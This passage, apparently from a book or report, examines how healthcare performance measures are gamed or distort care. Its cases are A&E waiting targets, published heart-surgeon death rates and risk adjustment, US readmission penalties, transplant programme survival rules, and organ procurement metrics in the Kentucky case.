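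The share of patients spending 12 hours or more in major A&E departments rose from around 3 per cent before the pandemic to around 10 per cent in 2025-26. The health service first set a numerical limit for these waits in 2025, at 10 per cent, and met it. The president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine said that more than 170,000 people waited over 12 hours in October 2026 (quoted in Church, 2026, *'Immediate' action needed on A&E crisis as 'brutal' winter on the horizon*).

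A four-hour limit gives hospitals little reason to hurry once a patient has passed it. That mattered less when only one patient in twenty waited longer than four hours. Now nearly two in five patients in major departments do, including many of the most seriously ill. But the National Audit Office mainly blames long waits on full wards and delays in sending recovered patients home, and nobody has shown that the target itself made the longest waits worse.

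### Heart surgeons' death rates

Death rates come much closer than emergency waiting times to measuring what patients care about, and American states began publishing them for heart surgery in the 1990s. New York released figures for hospitals in 1990 and for individual surgeons in 1991, after a newspaper sued for them. Pennsylvania followed in 1992.

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths, so a fair comparison needs **risk adjustment**, which corrects the results for how ill the patients were. New York's officials used the records of all bypass patients in the state to estimate how much age, kidney failure, lung disease and other factors raise the risk of death. Adding up the predicted risks of a surgeon's patients gives the number of deaths to expect. The published rate is then

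risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × state average

Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 people a year in a state where the average death rate is 2.4 per cent. The formula gives 190 of them a 2 per cent risk, which is correct. It gives the other ten a 10 per cent risk, but their true risk is 20 per cent because they are frail and the formula doesn't include frailty. The surgeon can lower an above-average death rate to the average in three ways.

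| What the surgeon does | Actual deaths, on average | Expected deaths | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operates on everybody and records their illnesses accurately | 5.8 | 4.8 | 2.9% |
| Improves the care and saves one more patient a year | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.4% |
| Records an extra illness for 50 patients, which doubles their predicted risk to 4% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 2.4% |
| Refuses to operate on the ten frail patients | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4% |

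The published rate is the same in the last three rows, but only better care saves a life. False records leave the number of deaths unchanged. If 40 per cent of the frail patients die without surgery, refusing to operate on them leads to two more deaths a year, because four of the ten die instead of two.

Refusing patients helps the surgeon only if the formula understates their risk. If the frail patients' true risk were 10 per cent, the surgeon's rate would average 2.4 per cent with or without them. But a surgeon at the bedside can notice things that aren't in the formula, and a surgeon who doesn't trust the formula may turn people away even when it is right.

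Luck adds to the worry because, as Bevan and Hood point out, when the death rate is about 2 per cent, a single extra death has a dramatic effect on a surgeon's figures for the year. An average surgeon who does 200 operations a year would expect four deaths, but would have seven or more in about one year in nine.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's risk-adjusted death rate had fallen by 41 per cent, from 4.17 per cent in 1989 to 2.45 per cent in 1992. The unadjusted rate fell by only 21 per cent, from 3.52 to 2.78 per cent. The rest of the improvement came from the risk adjustment, because patients were recorded as much sicker in 1992 than in 1989.

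In 1995, Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld doubted that New York's patients had become as much sicker as their records suggested. Between 1989 and 1991, the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 per cent, and the share with heart failure rose from 1.7 to 7.6 per cent. New York's population can't have changed that much in two years. Some of the rise may have come from more accurate recording, since hospitals had little reason to record these conditions carefully before they affected the published death rates. Either way, later patients looked sicker on paper than earlier ones with the same illnesses.

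Some of the fall in deaths was genuine. At St Peter's Hospital in Albany, the figures led staff to look at emergency patients, about a quarter of whom were dying after surgery. The staff began stabilising these patients before operating, and deaths among them fell sharply. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein later found that surgeons with the worst published results were much more likely than those with the best to stop performing bypasses in New York within two years. But deaths after bypass surgery were also falling elsewhere, and Massachusetts improved by a similar amount without publishing any figures.

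In a 2003 study, David Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons were avoiding sicker patients. They used Medicare records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which published death rates, with states that didn't. They judged how ill patients were by how much hospital care each had needed in the year before, because surgeons couldn't change that record by exaggerating an illness on a form.

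By that measure, patients having bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, while New York's own records made its patients look sicker. The researchers also found that patients with similar needs became more likely to be treated at the same hospitals, which suggests better matching of patients to hospitals.

Dranove and colleagues measured the overall effect by following everybody who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons couldn't change who was in that group by refusing to operate. Costs rose and health got worse, particularly for the sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

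That conclusion is less certain than the evidence of selection, because only two states introduced report cards and anything else that changed there at the same time could have affected the results. A more favourable study by Eric Peterson and colleagues in 1998 found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33 per cent among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally, and that elderly heart attack patients there became more likely to have a bypass. But an increase in operations doesn't rule out selection, because surgeons can operate on more people while turning away the sickest. Deaths after surgery also don't include patients who died because no surgeon would operate on them.

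In a survey of Pennsylvania heart specialists that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63 per cent of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on the most severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists said they found it harder to get such patients a surgeon. This doesn't seem to happen everywhere. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues examined over 25,000 bypass operations in north-west England and found that mortality fell after death rates were published, while surgeons operated on more high-risk patients. The count of high-risk patients came from the surgeons' own records, though, so the increase could reflect more thorough recording.

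New York eventually reduced the incentive to avoid treating the sickest patients. In 2006 it stopped including certain patients in cardiogenic shock in its published results for procedures to open blocked arteries. These patients' hearts can no longer pump enough blood. Doctors then treated more of them, though still fewer than in comparable states. The state gave up some information about its doctors' results, but a death rate is a poor measure of quality if doctors keep it low by leaving the sickest untreated.

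### Penalties for readmission

Many patients return to hospital soon after going home, sometimes because the hospital discharged them too early or didn't arrange their care properly. In 2010 the US Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Since October 2012 Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, has cut payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. The maximum cut began at 1 per cent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments and later rose to 3 per cent. The program first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia.

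The goal is better care, but hospitals can reduce readmissions without providing it. They can treat a returning patient in the emergency department, or keep them overnight "under observation", which doesn't count as an admission even if they have the same kind of bed as an admitted patient. Patients who die at home also count as not readmitted.

Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues found in 2016 that readmissions for the three conditions fell from 21.5 per cent in 2007 to 17.8 per cent in 2015, while observation stays rose from 2.6 to 4.7 per cent. Readmissions didn't fall most at the hospitals where observation stays rose most, which suggests that hospitals weren't simply substituting one for the other.

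A clerical change accounts for some of the improvement. At about the time the programme started, new billing standards let hospitals list more diagnoses for each patient. This made patients look sicker, so the risk adjustment raised the expected number of readmissions. Christopher Ody and colleagues calculated in 2019 that correcting for this change cut the apparent improvement by about half. The surgeon who recorded extra illnesses produced the same effect, but here it could happen without anyone trying to game the measure.

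Researchers disagree about whether the penalties caused deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015 and divided them into four periods of two and a half years, two before Congress passed the law and two after. Among heart failure patients, the share who died within 30 days of going home rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first and second periods, 0.49 between the second and third, and 0.52 between the third and fourth. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44. They took the first increase as the normal trend and associated any rise beyond it with the programme. Deaths after heart attacks showed no such rise.

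Most of the increase was among people who died without going back to hospital. This could be because hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed, or because more dying patients were choosing to go home or to a hospice.

Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) used similar Medicare records but tracked the death rate month by month. They found no significant change in its trend when Congress passed the law in 2010 or when the penalties began in 2012. In their data, the death rate within 30 days of discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4 per cent in 2006 to 9.2 per cent in 2014, but the rise began before the programme.

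Averaging over long periods removes most of the random variation, so Wadhera and colleagues could detect a small acceleration. But they had only one earlier change from which to judge the normal trend, and they would attribute to the penalties anything else that made deaths rise faster after 2010. Khera and colleagues' test of timing gives better evidence about the cause, but it can miss a small or gradual effect. With about 27,000 heart failure patients a month, chance alone typically moves the monthly death rate by about 0.16 points. An extra rise of 0.22 points spread over two and a half years would be about the smallest such a test could detect.

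If a hospital sends dying patients home sooner, deaths counted from discharge go up even though nobody's life is any shorter. Khera and colleagues found that fewer patients were dying in hospital. For pneumonia, deaths in hospital fell from 5.3 to 4.0 per cent while deaths in the month after discharge rose from 7.6 to 8.6 per cent. The combined rate was about 12.5 per cent in 2006 and 12.3 per cent in 2014. For heart failure, the combined rate rose from about 11.4 to 12.4 per cent, so a shift in the place of death can't explain all of the increase in deaths after discharge.

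Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which avoids this problem, and found no significant increase from the programme for any of the three conditions. That makes a large number of extra deaths unlikely, though a small effect on heart failure patients remains possible. Neither team had a good control group, because the penalties applied to nearly all ordinary hospitals at once.

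The economist Atul Gupta (2021) partly avoided this problem by comparing hospitals that could expect larger penalties with those that could expect smaller ones. Gupta concluded that the penalties reduced readmissions, partly through better care and partly because hospitals readmitted fewer of the patients who came back. Gupta also concluded that heart attack patients became less likely to die. This is the best evidence that the programme did some good, but it doesn't settle the question about heart failure.

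### Transplants and potential donors

From 2007, Medicare could withdraw approval from an American transplant programme if too many of its patients died or lost the new organ within a year. The number of deaths or lost organs was too high if it exceeded the expected number by more than three and by more than half, and if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

An average programme that expects three failures has about a 3 per cent chance of reaching seven by bad luck and failing this test. Losing Medicare's approval could close a programme, so even this small risk gave doctors good reason to keep failures well below that number.

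The safest way for a transplant programme to protect its one-year survival rate was to refuse risky patients and imperfect organs. Suppose somebody has an 85 per cent chance of living another year with an older donor's kidney and a 78 per cent chance on dialysis, so they should have the transplant. If the programme's other patients have a 96 per cent chance, this patient will lower its survival rate. Risk adjustment corrects for that only if it includes whatever makes this patient or this kidney risky. Patients who die on the waiting list aren't counted in one-year survival after a transplant.

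Jesse Schold and colleagues found in 2013 that kidney programmes with poor evaluations later did about 22 fewer transplants on average, while other programmes did about 8 more. Some of the struggling programmes may have needed to shrink, and insurers may have sent their patients elsewhere, so the finding doesn't prove that the cuts harmed patients. But Medicare's officials were concerned about unused organs and untreated patients, and in 2019 they stopped requiring good one-year results for renewing approval. The national transplant network has since begun to judge programmes partly by how many organ offers they accept and how many patients die while waiting. In July 2025 Medicare also began a trial payment scheme for about a hundred kidney transplant hospitals, in which 60 of the 100 points in a hospital's score depend on the number of transplants.

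Separate organisations collect the organs, and the government judges them by other measures. Each American region has one non-profit group that finds donors, gets consent and arranges the surgery. Under a rule from late 2020, Medicare compares these groups by the share of suitable deaths in their region that lead to a donation and by how many organs are transplanted. The lowest-ranked groups were to lose their certification in 2026.

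In July 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services published findings about the organ procurement group serving Kentucky. Investigators reviewed 351 cases in which donation was authorised but did not go ahead, and found worrying features in 103. In 73 of these the patient had shown neurological signs incompatible with donation, and at least 28 patients may still have been alive when organ procurement began. One of them, Anthony Thomas Hoover, moved and cried before the planned surgery in 2021 and survived.

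Performance measures could plausibly have contributed. The new rule rewards donations, and the group knew about it for most or all of the period under review. In a New York Times investigation that July, medical workers in several states described pressure to get more organs. More than 40 per cent of dead donors now give organs after their hearts stop, usually when doctors withdraw life support, rather than after brain death. In these cases, someone has to judge whether a patient who still has some brain function might recover.

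But the government's findings don't establish that link. The government blamed poor neurological assessments, weak coordination with the patients' doctors, questionable consent and mistakes about the cause of illness, especially after drug overdoses. Staff may also have continued because over 100,000 Americans were waiting for an organ. Donation after the heart stops was already growing before 2020. Under the rule, the group gets no credit for a case that staff abandon. The review covered only one group and didn't compare its conduct before and after the rule, or with that of groups at less risk of losing their certification. Either comparison would be a better test of whether the measures affected the group's conduct.

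Medicare's two rates for these groups would not have revealed the problem, because both are based on deaths, donations and transplants. A patient who wakes up and goes home appears in neither. Congress learned of the Hoover case because a former employee of the Kentucky group wrote to a committee about it.
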